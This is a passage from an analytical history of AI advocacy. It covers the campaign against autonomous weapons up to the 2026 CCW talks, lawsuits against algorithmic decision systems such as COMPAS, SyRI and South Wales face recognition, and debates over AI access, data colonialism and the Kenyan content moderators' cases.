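FLI published its own open letter in July 2015. About 4,500 AI and robotics researchers had signed it by 2020, according to Belfield's *Activism by the AI Community* (2020). The signatories feared a global arms race that would make autonomous weapons as cheap and common as Kalashnikov rifles. Terrorists could buy them on the black market, and dictators could use them to subdue a population or kill members of one ethnic group. The signatories also appealed to professional interest, since most AI researchers did not want weapons to discredit their field. They called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control", a phrase that Article 36, a British disarmament group, had introduced to the debate in 2013.

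FLI made the same case to the public in *Slaughterbots*, a short film it produced with Russell in November 2017. In the film, swarms of palm-sized drones use face recognition to find politicians and students and kill them with small explosive charges. The Campaign showed it to diplomats in Geneva.

Lanier had described almost the same weapon three years earlier, to support the opposite conclusion. He imagined a cheap assassination drone that anyone could make on a 3-D printer. He thought it did not matter whether teenagers, terrorists or an AI system sent it out to kill, and called the focus on the algorithm "a massive misdirection" from the political problem of controlling the drones. This is a good reason to regulate the hardware whatever one thinks of superintelligence, but Lanier overlooked that the algorithm would let far fewer people carry out a mass killing. A thousand remotely piloted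 drones need many pilots, any of whom might refuse, while one person could release a thousand autonomous ones.

A treaty requiring human control over the use of force would have addressed the concerns of both Human Rights Watch and FLI. It would have kept a person involved who could apply the law and be held accountable, as Human Rights Watch wanted. It would also have limited the scale of killing, FLI's concern, because people have limited time and may refuse to kill. Existential-risk groups considered drones less dangerous than superintelligence, but a ban would have slowed one arms race and given states some practice in limiting AI together.

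As with face recognition, better technology could ease some concerns about autonomous weapons and aggravate others. Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, argued that machines might one day follow the laws of war more reliably than frightened or vengeful soldiers. If they did, the concern about distinguishing civilians from fighters would be much weaker, although the objection from dignity would remain. FLI's worry would grow, because a drone that never misses its intended victim is a better tool for a massacre.

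### What researchers could refuse to build

The campaign got its quickest results from employers. In April 2018, 50 researchers announced a boycott of the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology because they suspected that one of its centres was developing autonomous weapons with the arms company Hanwha Systems. Belfield reports that the institute soon said it would not work on such weapons. That month, some 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, the company's work for the US Department of Defense, and in June Google announced that it would not renew the contract.

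Belfield attributes these successes partly to AI researchers' bargaining power. AI specialists were scarce, and even those with little industry experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year, so employers had reason to keep them happy. Technology companies also depend on consumers and need staff to maintain their products. Belfield's other explanation is that AI researchers formed what political scientists call an epistemic community, a network of recognised experts with shared beliefs and a common policy aim. Such a network tends to be persuasive when an issue is new and technical, and before the terms of debate are settled.

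This account fits the Google and Korean cases well, since each employer changed course within weeks or months of a public threat or protest. It is less helpful for comparing framings, because Belfield counts existential-risk researchers, fairness researchers and campaigners as one "AI community", and an employee could sign the Google letter out of concern for civilians, fear of an arms race or dislike of any military work. Belfield also worked at the Cambridge centre that Tallinn had co-founded, so he was describing the achievements of his own circle. Bargaining power also could not achieve all the campaign's aims, because a boycott can stop one university but not a government's own weapons laboratories.

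### From a place on the UN agenda to a veto

The talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts particular arms. Its member states agreed in late 2013 to begin considering autonomous weapons. FLI did not yet exist, so the Campaign and the experts who had helped it deserve the credit for getting the subject onto the agenda. In December 2016, after FLI's letter, the member states decided to start formal discussions, and the letter may have contributed to that decision.

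In August 2017, 116 robotics and AI specialists, including Musk and Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind, wrote to the UN about its upcoming talks. Morris (2017), in *Elon Musk and AI Experts Call for Total Ban on Robotic Weapons*, noted that the accompanying press release called for a ban, while the letter itself was more cautious. This difference let people who supported a treaty and people who were only worried appear on the same side. By July 2018, when technology leaders signed another pledge, 26 countries attending the talks had announced support for some kind of ban, according to the World Economic Forum's *These tech leaders have signed a pledge against killer robots* (2018).

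Belfield now seems to have been too hopeful in 2020 when he likened the campaign's prospects to those of the landmine and cluster-munition campaigns at a similar stage. Each of those campaigns won a treaty within about five years, and both treaties were negotiated at conferences outside the CCW, so opponents could not block them. Landmine campaigners could also point to large numbers of dead and injured civilians. Belfield recognised that the lack of such figures for autonomous weapons might limit the case for a ban.

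The CCW makes decisions by consensus, so one objecting state can stop an agreement. In July 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a binding agreement by 2026. That December, the UN General Assembly, which does not require consensus, passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4, but its resolutions do not bind states.

The CCW held its seventh review conference in Geneva over five days in November 2026, a few weeks before that deadline. Midway through, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). That is substantial growth from the 26 of 2018, even allowing for the count coming from a campaigner, though the 98 do not necessarily want the same prohibitions as the 26 did.

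*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces how the text changed through the last night. The proposal to negotiate a "framework protocol" was changed to a protocol, and then to an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that would include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to those words. By half past three, "negotiate" had been replaced with "elaborate" and the prohibitions had been removed.

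Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and blames both Russia and the United States. An Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), confirms the main result, that states will "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 with no commitment to binding rules. It attributes the charge of obstruction to activists, who mostly blamed Russia. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass might be half empty.

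Thirteen years of campaigning made autonomous weapons a permanent subject of diplomacy and won the support of most states that took a position, but did not produce a treaty. Activists told the Associated Press that drones able to strike targets independently had already appeared in some conflicts, though not on a wide scale.

### A joint campaign with a narrow subject

FLI and Stop Killer Robots were still on the same side in Geneva, and their language had converged. Tegmark condemned a decision to keep talking "while these weapons enable atrocities", a phrase that could have come from a humanitarian organisation, and Nicole van Rooijen, the campaign's director, warned of a danger to "civilians and humanity". But the two groups never formed a wider alliance over the rest of AI policy.

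The weapons campaign and the digital-rights groups remained separate partly because of the subject itself. Humanitarian and disarmament organisations led the campaign, while groups such as EDRi and Access Now concentrated on domestic surveillance and discrimination. Human Rights Watch could have connected them, since it worked on the weapons campaign and had endorsed the Toronto Declaration. But the EU's AI Act, which soon absorbed much of the digital-rights groups' attention, excludes systems used only for military purposes, so it could not provide the one remedy that advocates of both framings already supported.

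The researchers behind each framing also had little contact. In 2021, Andrus and colleagues described AI safety and machine-learning fairness as separate fields that exchanged few ideas, one concerned with extinction and the other with inequality. Safety researchers worked on distant outcomes in very general terms, while fairness researchers studied particular systems and imperfect data. Safety researchers had no conference of their own and met at workshops within larger ones. This evidence comes from universities, so it applies only indirectly to campaign groups, but those groups drew their experts from universities too.

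The two sides' different priorities would have caused friction even if they had had more contact. Someone who agrees with Bostrom that existential risk should be the first four priorities has little reason to spend money or political capital on a welfare office's fraud scores. An organisation whose members face those scores has little reason to wait for a solution to the control problem. Both sides could oppose autonomous weapons without choosing between these priorities, because the weapons were a present danger to civilians and also an early test of whether humans could keep control of AI. Stop Killer Robots has since developed the rights-based argument, with campaign material on racial bias, gender and "digital dehumanisation". FLI used an open letter for a different purpose in 2023, when it called for a pause.

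## Lawsuits against automated decisions (2016–2021)

A lawsuit over one government's software needs only a claimant with a good case and a judge who agrees, whereas a treaty on autonomous weapons needs the consent of many governments. Campaigners bring such lawsuits, known as strategic litigation, to help other people as well as the claimant. But they have to frame the danger narrowly, by identifying a specific decision about a particular person, a defendant who breached an existing duty, and a remedy that a court can order, such as a new hearing or an end to the practice. A judge cannot rule on a general complaint on its own, such as that poor people live under more surveillance than rich people, even if it is true.

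Claimants won most of the main cases of this period, usually on narrower grounds than they had argued. They lost the earliest one.

### Loomis: a secret score at sentencing

Wisconsin prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS, the software that ProPublica had tested in Florida, rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The judge mentioned the rating when ruling out probation and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five under supervision.

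In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), Loomis, an ordinary defendant who wanted a new sentence, argued that the score had denied him due process, the constitutional right to fair legal procedure. He said that he could not check the score because Northpointe kept its formula secret, that the score described groups of offenders and not him, and that it took his sex into account. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments. It reasoned that Loomis could check the 21 answers about his record that the report used, and could argue that the score was wrong. It accepted group data as long as the judge also considered the individual, and it accepted the use of sex because men and women reoffend at different rates.

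The Wisconsin Supreme Court did limit how judges may use COMPAS scores. A score may not be the deciding factor in whether someone can live safely in the community, and every report containing one must carry written cautions. One of these tells judges that some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk. The court cited ProPublica's investigation, published seven weeks earlier, which is unusually clear evidence of journalism affecting an official text.

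It is doubtful that the cautions affect sentences. A judge who learns that the formula is secret still cannot tell whether a particular score is too high. Loomis's judge also said that he would have imposed the same sentence without the score, which a defendant can hardly disprove. Equivant, the company that sells COMPAS, treated the ruling as an endorsement, and its *Wisconsin vs. Loomis* announced that the court "affirms the use of COMPAS in sentencing". The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

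### Houston: teachers who could not check the arithmetic

From 2011 the Houston school district rated teachers partly with EVAAS, a program from the software company SAS. EVAAS compared the progress of a teacher's pupils in standardised tests with the state average, then divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty, to produce the teacher's score. Scores below −2 fell into the lowest of five categories, so −2.01 and −1.99 produced different ratings, although the teachers' expert saw no meaningful difference between them. The district aimed to retain no more than 15 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective.

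Nine teachers and their union sued the Houston school district in 2014, according to Education Week (2017). In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas compared their position with that of two air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs over drug tests. The controllers could not retest their urine samples because the samples no longer existed, and an appeal court had held that due process entitled them to do so. The Houston teachers could not check their scores either, because SAS kept its program secret even from the district, which did not audit the scores. The district had also told teachers that it could not recalculate one person's score without paying to rerun the whole analysis, which might change everyone else's.

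Judge Stephen Smith let this claim go forward and dismissed the others. He did not find that the scores were biased or that they failed to measure good teaching, and he wrote that the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". SAS did not have to reveal its program, but the district had to give up the policy if a secret program was incompatible with due process.

Loomis had made nearly the same complaint about secrecy. The cases differed mainly in how much the score mattered. Both authorities said their score was one factor among several, but Houston's own documents set targets for removing teachers with low scores, so Smith did not believe the district. Claimants without such documents would have a weaker case.

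In October 2017 the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not independently test, according to a union press release reprinted in *Good News VAM Is Dead in Houston* (Ravitch, 2017). The American Federation of Teachers expected this to end such dismissals in practice, because the district had no contractor able or willing to meet the court's standard. But Houston had already ended its contract with SAS in 2016. The lawsuit may have influenced that decision, though the ruling came too late to do so, and the settlement mainly made it harder for the district to return to the old system.

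### Arkansas: home care by algorithm

Arkansas pays for carers to help disabled and elderly people wash, dress and eat at home. Until 2016, a nurse decided how many hours each person needed. From that year, the nurse had to ask more than 280 questions, and software used the answers to put the person into one of 23 groups, each with a fixed number of hours. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *ARChoices*, a guide for people in the programme, reports that 47 percent of them, or about 4,000 people, had lost hours by May 2016. Senior officials testified that they could not explain the algorithm and knew of nobody in the department who could. In one trial, the state's software and the founder of the grouping system produced different results for the same client. The guide comes from the claimants' lawyers, but much of this information came from the state during the litigation.

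Legal Aid's first victory was for Ethel Jacobs. In *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (2016), the US District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas ruled that the state had not given her proper notice, but rejected her claim that the programme lacked ascertainable standards, meaning rules clear enough to show who should get what. Seven other people sued in state court in January 2017. They alleged that hours had been cut by an average of 43 percent, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), and quickly won a temporary order protecting their own hours.

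Judge Wendell Griffen did not bar the algorithm for everyone in the programme, which served about 8,800 people, until May 2018. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Judge* (2018) reported that a week later he had to order the Arkansas Department of Human Services to stop again. The department's *Court Ordered Information* explains that he ruled against it because the state's public notice of the new rule had failed to describe the change in assessment. The ruling did not depend on whether the algorithm gave people enough care, so the state could have brought back the same algorithm by announcing it properly.

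Arkansas chose a different tool, called ARIA, and adopted a new rule. The state's supreme court then dismissed the appeal over the old rule as moot, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019). The old algorithm had cut people's hours, but the new assessment removed some people from the programme altogether. According to state figures in Arkansas Business' *As Medicaid Denials Surge, Some Question Optum Assessments*, 17 percent of 2,431 current users and 33 percent of 1,207 new applicants received nothing. Kevin De Liban, the lawyer leading the litigation, wrote in *ARChoices Update* (2019) that more than 85 people had called Legal Aid within nine months, most of them about to lose all their care.

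The claimants sued again, this time naming individual officials, because a state is generally immune from claims for lost benefits. According to *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by the claimants' lawyers, the state settled for almost $500,000 and promised clearer notices and a fairer appeals process. The Arkansas Department of Human Services (2024) manual for providers still included ARIA.

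Arkansas had reason not to return to the nurses' judgment, because federal officials had approved the programme on the understanding that the state would use an objective tool, and two nurses can assess the same person differently. But a consistent tool can still give people too few hours of care.

### SyRI: the Dutch court's reasoning

The Dutch government used SyRI, short for Systeem Risico Indicatie, to look for possible fraud in benefits, taxes and employment. The system combined records from several public bodies, such as the tax authority and the immigration service, and could draw on 17 categories of data. Each warning sign added points to a person's score, and rarer signs added more. If the score passed a cutoff, analysts reviewed the case and could issue a "risk report", which marked the person as worth investigating. By the time of the trial, the government had used SyRI only in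 what it called problem districts.

A coalition including the Dutch section of the International Commission of Jurists and the group Privacy First sued over SyRI in March 2018, joined by the trade union federation FNV and two well-known writers. In *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), the Hague District Court dismissed the writers' claims because they could not show that SyRI had processed their data. Few people could have shown this, since the law did not require the government to tell them. The case could proceed without an identified victim because Dutch law lets some organisations sue in the general interest.

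Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life. A government may interfere with it only in accordance with the law, and only when necessary in a democratic society for a purpose such as the country's economic wellbeing. Both sides agreed that SyRI interfered with private life, so the court first considered how serious the interference was.

The state described SyRI as a simple decision tree that compared existing records. The claimants called it a dragnet that used deep learning, a technique in which software finds its own patterns in large amounts of data. The court could not check either description because the state refused to reveal the model, saying people would change their behaviour to avoid detection. The court assumed that SyRI did not yet use deep learning, but noted that the law allowed it. It also found that a risk report significantly affected a person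 even if no penalty followed, because officials could keep the report for two years and share it with the police.

To be in accordance with the law, the interference had to rest on rules clear enough for people to foresee how they apply. The court did not decide whether the rules were clear enough, because the legislation failed on necessity anyway.

The Hague District Court assessed necessity in two parts. It first accepted that there was a pressing social need to fight fraud, which cost hundreds of millions of euros by the state's figures. The claimants argued that SyRI's projects had produced no results, but the court did not require the state to prove in advance that the system worked. It then considered whether the law struck a fair balance between fighting fraud and protecting private life, and ruled that it did not.

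The court objected mainly to SyRI's secrecy. People could not defend themselves against a risk report if they did not know that it existed or how the system had produced it. The court also saw a risk that SyRI would make biased connections based on low income or an immigrant background. It objected that nobody outside the government could check whether this had happened, though it did not find that it had.

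The other reason was the quantity of data. Each public body checked whether its own records were necessary for a project, but no independent body reviewed the combined records beforehand. An advisory group looked at proposed projects, but its advice was not binding, and its members represented agencies with an interest in catching fraud.

On 5 February 2020 the court declared that the SyRI provisions had no binding effect. It left in place a separate provision that let the same agencies exchange data, and refused to order the state to disclose the model or destroy the data it had collected. It did not decide whether SyRI broke the EU's ban on certain fully automated decisions. A government could meet most of the court's objections with more disclosure and an independent review.

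Philip Alston, the UN's expert on extreme poverty, had supported the claimants in court. He called the decision "a strong legal precedent", according to Scoop's *Landmark ruling by Dutch court stops govt spying attempts* (2020). The ruling was an influential example, but a Dutch district court cannot bind courts elsewhere, and no higher court confirmed the reasoning because the government did not appeal. OpenGlobalRights' *Landmark judgment from Netherlands on digital welfare states* expressed disappointment that the judges had accepted the need for fraud detection so readily. In 2024 the Dutch senate approved a broader law on data sharing between agencies, which opponents had nicknamed "Super SyRI".

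### The childcare-benefits scandal was a different case

Campaigners often conflate SyRI with the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded repayments that ruined many of them. The authority used its own risk model to choose which applications to check, and for years the model counted foreign nationality as a risk factor. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, almost a year after the SyRI judgment.

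The parents were not claimants in the SyRI case, and SyRI did not select them. Parents, their lawyers, journalists and members of parliament exposed the scandal. Software caused only part of the damage, because officials also applied a harsh rule that could make a family repay a whole year's benefit over a small mistake. Merging the two cases blames SyRI for ruining thousands of families, which nobody has traced to it, and suggests that the court stopped a disaster it never considered. The scandal is better evidence of what risk scoring can do to people than the SyRI judgment, which is more useful for showing what a court will require of a government that uses it.

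### Two British cases in August 2020

South Wales Police scanned Ed Bridges's face while he was shopping in Cardiff and again at a protest against the arms trade, according to New Law Journal's *Surveillance technology unlawful* (2020). The force's system compared people in a live video feed with a watchlist and deleted the images that did not match. It could check 50 faces a second against up to 800 wanted people, according to the UK Police Law Blog's *Let's face it*. The blog compared the system to posting officers with perfect memories in a crowd, which nobody would have thought unlawful. But such officers would be rare and expensive, which would limit how often a force could use them.

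Bridges, represented by the civil-liberties group Liberty, lost in the High Court in 2019 but won on three of five grounds in the Court of Appeal (*R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police*, 2020). Tomlinson (2020), in *Use of automatic facial recognition technology unlawful*, lists the failures: the scanning was not in accordance with the law under Article 8, the police had not properly assessed its effect on data protection, and they had breached their duty to consider equality. On Article 8, the judges objected that officers had too much freedom to choose whom to put on the watchlist and where to place the cameras. On equality, they held that the force had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased, though they did not find that it was.

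SCL's *South Wales Police use of facial recognition technology was proportionate* (2020) emphasised that the court also found the force's use of the system proportionate. The British judges' Article 8 ruling, which accepted the balance but found the rules too vague, was almost the opposite of the Dutch ruling, which found SyRI's balance unfair and left open whether its rules were clear enough. Deka Chambers' *Judgment in Bridges* (2020) called the result a narrow victory. South Wales Police could correct the faults with better policies and more testing, and the force later resumed live face recognition.

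A week before that judgment, the Home Office agreed to stop using a tool that sorted visa applications into red, amber and green. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants had begun a legal challenge with Foxglove, a non-profit technology law group. They objected that the tool used nationality to decide who got a red rating and closer scrutiny. They also described a feedback loop like the one in fraud records, in which refusals counted against a nationality and led to more scrutiny and then more refusals. The Home Office promised a redesign but did not accept the allegations. Because the challenge ended without a hearing, no court decided whether the tool was discriminatory, and the case set no precedent.

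### Did the cases shape regulation?

The systems in these lawsuits closely match those that the EU's AI Act singles out.

| System in court | Probable position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| COMPAS | High-risk: assessing reoffending or assisting courts |
| Houston's teacher scores | High-risk: evaluating or dismissing workers |
| Arkansas's home-care algorithm | High-risk, if it counts as AI: access to public benefits |
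| SyRI | High-risk, if it counts as AI: access to public benefits |
| South Wales face recognition | Banned for live police use, with exceptions |
| British visa tool | High-risk, if it counts as AI: examining visa applications |

This match is weak evidence of influence, because the Act's high-risk list covers decisions that can seriously damage someone's life, and people tend to sue over the same decisions. The EU had also restricted fully automated decisions in its 2016 data protection law, before any of these rulings. The SyRI judgment came 14 months before the Commission's proposal, so it could have affected the draft. The Act mentions none of the six cases, but EU laws seldom cite national judgments, so the omission does not prove much.

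The lawsuits' documented effects are more directly tied to the courts. The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas cited *Loomis* as an early example of the same conflict between secret software and due process. The British government revised its code of practice on surveillance cameras in 2021 to take account of *Bridges*. These changes are modest, but the evidence for them is much better than the evidence for any effect on the AI Act.

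Litigation also reaches some systems that the Act may not cover. The Act's definition of AI excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. Arkansas's algorithm, with its fixed groups and hours, might well fall outside it, and so might SyRI if it was a simple decision tree. Neither court needed to decide whether the software was intelligent. But regulation can require testing before anyone loses their care, while the claimants in Arkansas had to lose it first and then wait more than two years for a general order.

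### From public authorities to chatbot makers

Constitutional and human-rights duties bind public authorities directly, so litigators needed other laws to challenge companies. Clearview AI had copied billions of photographs from the internet and sold police a tool for searching them by face. The ACLU sued the company in 2020 under an Illinois law that requires companies to get consent before recording someone's facial measurements. In a 2022 settlement, Clearview agreed to stop selling most private companies in the United States access to its database, but it could still sell to police outside Illinois.

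European groups, including Privacy International and noyb, complained about Clearview to data protection authorities in 2021. Italy, Greece and France each fined the company €20 million in 2022, though regulators struggled to enforce their decisions against a company with no European office. The AI Act now bans building face-recognition databases by indiscriminately copying images from the internet or security cameras. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 did not include this ban, and Parliament supported adding it in 2023, after the fines. Of all the legal challenges, this one seems the most likely to have influenced the Act, although the order of events does not rule out other causes.

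Lawsuits over chatbots extended the method to general-purpose AI. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, whose service lets people chat with fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. She argued that the company had negligently designed a product that made children emotionally dependent on it. The company replied that the chatbot's words were protected speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in ChatGPT before his suicide, brought similar claims against OpenAI in California. OpenAI denied responsibility.

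These cases still involve a named person and an existing legal duty, but they challenge a product's design instead of an official decision. This makes causation harder to prove. When Arkansas's program put someone in a group with fewer hours, the cut followed automatically, whereas a suicide usually has several causes and a company can point to the others. The families can seek damages, which most of the Arkansas claimants could not. But a company can pay damages without changing its product's design, unless a court order or settlement requires the change.

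## Development organisations between access and exploitation (2017–2024)

Most of the claimants in these lawsuits objected to software that a government or company had used on them. UN agencies and aid donors worried more that useful software would never reach some people. Many campaigners in Africa, Asia and Latin America thought that poorer countries were already supplying the AI industry with data and cheap labour and getting little in return.

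Both framings begin with inequality between countries but lead to different remedies. People who lack access need more computers, data and training, while people who are being exploited may need a right to refuse or an employer they can sue.

### The fear of being left out

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunications agency, held its first AI for Good summit in Geneva in June 2017 to find ways to use AI for the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets for 2030 on matters such as hunger, health and schooling. Technology companies took part from the start. Under the access framing, the danger was that a rural clinic, for example, would never get a diagnostic tool, so it made sense to treat the company that made the tool as a partner.

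UN Global Pulse, the Secretary-General's data unit, built software at its Kampala laboratory to transcribe Ugandan talk radio in languages such as Luganda and Acholi, so that officials could learn what callers reported about disease or poor services. In 2020, Canada's International Development Research Centre and the Swedish aid agency Sida put 20 million Canadian dollars into launching AI4D Africa, which paid African researchers and universities to develop their own expertise. Britain and other donors announced a larger, £80 million programme at the Bletchley summit in 2023.

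Togo provides some of the best evidence for the access argument. In 2020 the government wanted to send emergency cash to poor people by mobile phone, but it had no register of household incomes. Researchers used satellite images to identify the 100 poorest districts, then surveyed a sample of phone users and trained a model to estimate each subscriber's poverty from phone records. Emily Aiken, Joshua Blumenstock and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2022 that this method wrongly excluded 4 to 21 percent fewer people than the geographic methods the government had considered, but 9 to 35 percent more than a hypothetical full household register would have.

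The software was therefore worth using only because Togo lacked something better. That is usual in poor countries, and it is a good reason not to judge every system by European standards. SyRI, the Dutch fraud-detection system, used records the state already held to flag people as possible fraudsters, while Togo's model found people the state would otherwise have missed. But the model could not find anyone without a phone. It also relied on records that phone companies had collected for other purposes, and a government able to analyse those records this way could also use them to identify its critics.

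### Data colonialism

The media scholars Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias developed the idea of "data colonialism" in 2018. Colonial powers had treated land and labour as free to take. Couldry and Mejias argued that companies similarly treat the records of people's daily lives as raw material, collecting them through services that people can hardly avoid and keeping the profit. Their argument applied to people everywhere, including in rich countries. In 2020, the cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane applied a related argument to Africa, warning that Western companies were taking control of essential services there while describing their work as help.

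That year, Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac added the complaint that companies test systems on people with little legal protection. They cited Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that worked on elections in Nigeria in 2015 and Kenya in 2017. Kenya did not pass a data protection law until 2019. The objection is about consent, so it matters little that the consultancy's methods probably did not change many votes. European campaigners later tried and failed to stop companies from exporting AI systems that the EU had banned at home.

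Colonial governments killed people and took their land, whereas someone whose data a company copies still has it and often gets a free service. The comparison with colonialism is therefore more convincing as a claim about bargaining power than about harm. In December 2025 Uganda agreed to give the United States access to the health data of millions of citizens, according to a ProPublica investigation that Techdirt republished. Refusing would probably have cost Uganda more than a billion dollars for treating HIV, malaria and other diseases. Frank Ssekamwa, a Ugandan lawyer, called the choice "the essence of digital colonialism". Zambia, Zimbabwe and Ghana rejected their first offers, so governments had some room to bargain, although their patients had no say. The agreement covered medical records whether or not AI was involved, and it came from a donor, the kind of organisation that the access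 framing treats as the solution.

Critics of extraction also proposed alternatives. Just Security's *Beyond AI Safety Narratives*, an essay by human rights advocates, endorsed a plan by Joana Varon, Sasha Costanza-Chock and Timnit Gebru for small models built for particular tasks, using data that communities control and worker cooperatives label. Part of this already existed. Masakhane, a network of mostly African researchers, had published translation benchmarks for more than 30 African languages by 2020. Projects like this satisfy both framings, since they extend AI to new users and leave control with the people who supplied the data. But much of their funding comes from the same donors and companies.

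### Kenya's data workers

The best-documented labour dispute was in Kenya. OpenAI hired Sama, a San Francisco company with a large office in Nairobi, to have workers read and label thousands of descriptions of violence and sexual abuse. The labelled text was needed to train a filter that would stop ChatGPT from producing similar descriptions. BigDATAwire's *OpenAI Outsourced Data Labeling to Kenyan Workers* (2023) summarises an investigation by *TIME* magazine, which found that the lowest-paid labellers took home between $1.32 and $1.44 an hour. According to *TIME*, OpenAI's contract paid Sama $12.50 an hour, so these workers received about 11 percent of the fee. Sama replied that the fee also covered its buildings, benefits and other costs.

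Sama had a reasonable case on wages alone. The minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was about $1.52 an hour, and the company claimed to have lifted more than 50,000 people out of poverty. But the comparison with a receptionist's wage didn't account for the work itself, which involved reading about child abuse.

The lawsuits concern Facebook, not the ChatGPT contract, which nobody has tested in court. Sama's staff in Nairobi decided whether Facebook posts broke the rules. Some of them told the Associated Press that they earned $414 a month watching horrific material for eight hours a day, according to ABC News' *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court*. *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) describes a moderator, formerly a university science teacher, who came across his friends' faces within weeks of starting.

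| Filed | Claimants | Main complaint | Latest stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | Daniel Motaung, a former moderator | Human trafficking, poor conditions, union busting | Ruling postponed in February 2026 |
| December 2022 | Two Ethiopians and Kenya's Katiba Institute | Facebook spread incitement during the Tigray war | Argument over new evidence in November 2026 |
| March 2023 | About 185 former moderators | Unfair dismissal and blacklisting | Ruling postponed in February 2026 |

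Besides money, Motaung demanded, among other things, protection for unions and an independent human rights audit of Sama's Nairobi office, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. His central demand, Nothias explains in *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts*, was for the mental health support that Facebook gives moderators in other countries. Facebook had agreed in 2020 to pay American moderators $52 million for psychological harm.

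Facebook's parent company, Meta, argued that Kenyan courts had no authority over it because it was not registered in Kenya and Sama employed the moderators. The employment court disagreed in February 2023. Meta offered its services to Kenyans and earned advertising revenue there, and the court accepted that it could be a party to the dispute even though Sama had signed the contracts. In the dismissal case, another judge called Meta the moderators' "true employer", partly because they worked in Facebook's software, and ordered the company to provide psychiatric care. Mediation failed that October. In September 2024 the Court of Appeal ruled that both cases could go to trial.

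The ruling gave outsourced workers a way to take the company at the top of the chain to court, which is more than any UN text has done for them. It did not decide whether anyone had mistreated them. The employment court was due to rule in both cases on 12 February 2026 but postponed its decision without setting a new date, according to allAfrica's *Delay in Meta Moderators Case Sparks Outcry From Petitioners* (2026). Meta had earlier answered complaints about working conditions by saying that it requires its partners to provide industry-leading conditions, according to a Reuters report on MyJoyOnline. A further 30 former moderators are seeking 3.6 billion shillings, according to Muthoni's *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*.

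The Ethiopian case applies the extraction argument to users. Abrham Meareg's father, a chemistry professor, was shot dead in November 2021 after Facebook posts identified him as Tigrayan and linked him to rebels. The claimants want Facebook to limit the spread of hateful posts, hire enough moderators who know the local languages, and set up a fund of about $1.6 billion for victims. Gathimba (2026), in *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, explains that the High Court accepted the case because Facebook's moderation centre was operating in Nairobi when the claimants sued. Sama stopped that work three months later. A company that had never moderated content in Kenya might have been harder to sue there, which may give companies a reason to base moderation elsewhere.

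Kenya's government saw the same jobs as the country's way into the AI economy. *Inside Kenya's Hidden Deals with Big Tech* (Atieno, Chukunzira and Saba, 2026) reports that Sama took its legal troubles to the president, and that the state has had at least 12 publicly documented dealings with global technology companies since 2023. Gathimba argues that the government has in effect taken Meta's side. The government's fear of losing jobs had a basis. Sama announced 1,108 redundancies in Nairobi after another Meta contract ended (Capital FM, *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit*, 2026).

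*Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that in November 2026 The Oversight Lab, an African human rights organisation, asked for compensation and tighter regulation of outsourcing. But any country that raises its labour standards alone, including Kenya, risks sending the work to another, which is an argument for common rules.

### What reached the UN texts

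In November 2021, the 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, the first global agreement on AI ethics. The access framing is prominent in its statement that technologically advanced countries have a responsibility of solidarity with the least advanced, so that all share the benefits. The Recommendation also rejects the use of AI for mass surveillance or social scoring, as digital-rights groups have demanded. It is not binding and gives content moderators and welfare claimants no right to sue. UNESCO has since helped governments assess how ready they are to apply it, which may change what ministries do.

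In March 2024 the UN General Assembly combined the framings again in a resolution on AI for sustainable development. Most of it is about helping poorer countries use AI, but it also calls on states to stop using systems that are "impossible to operate in compliance with international human rights law". Just Security's essay quotes that passage with approval, though states did not have to agree on which systems it covered.

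The Global Digital Compact followed in September 2024. Its first two objectives are to close digital divides and widen participation in the digital economy. The other three cover a safe online space that respects human rights, data governance, and international AI governance. Governments agreed to create a scientific panel and an annual dialogue on AI. They also asked for proposals on paying for AI training and equipment in developing countries, but did not commit any money.

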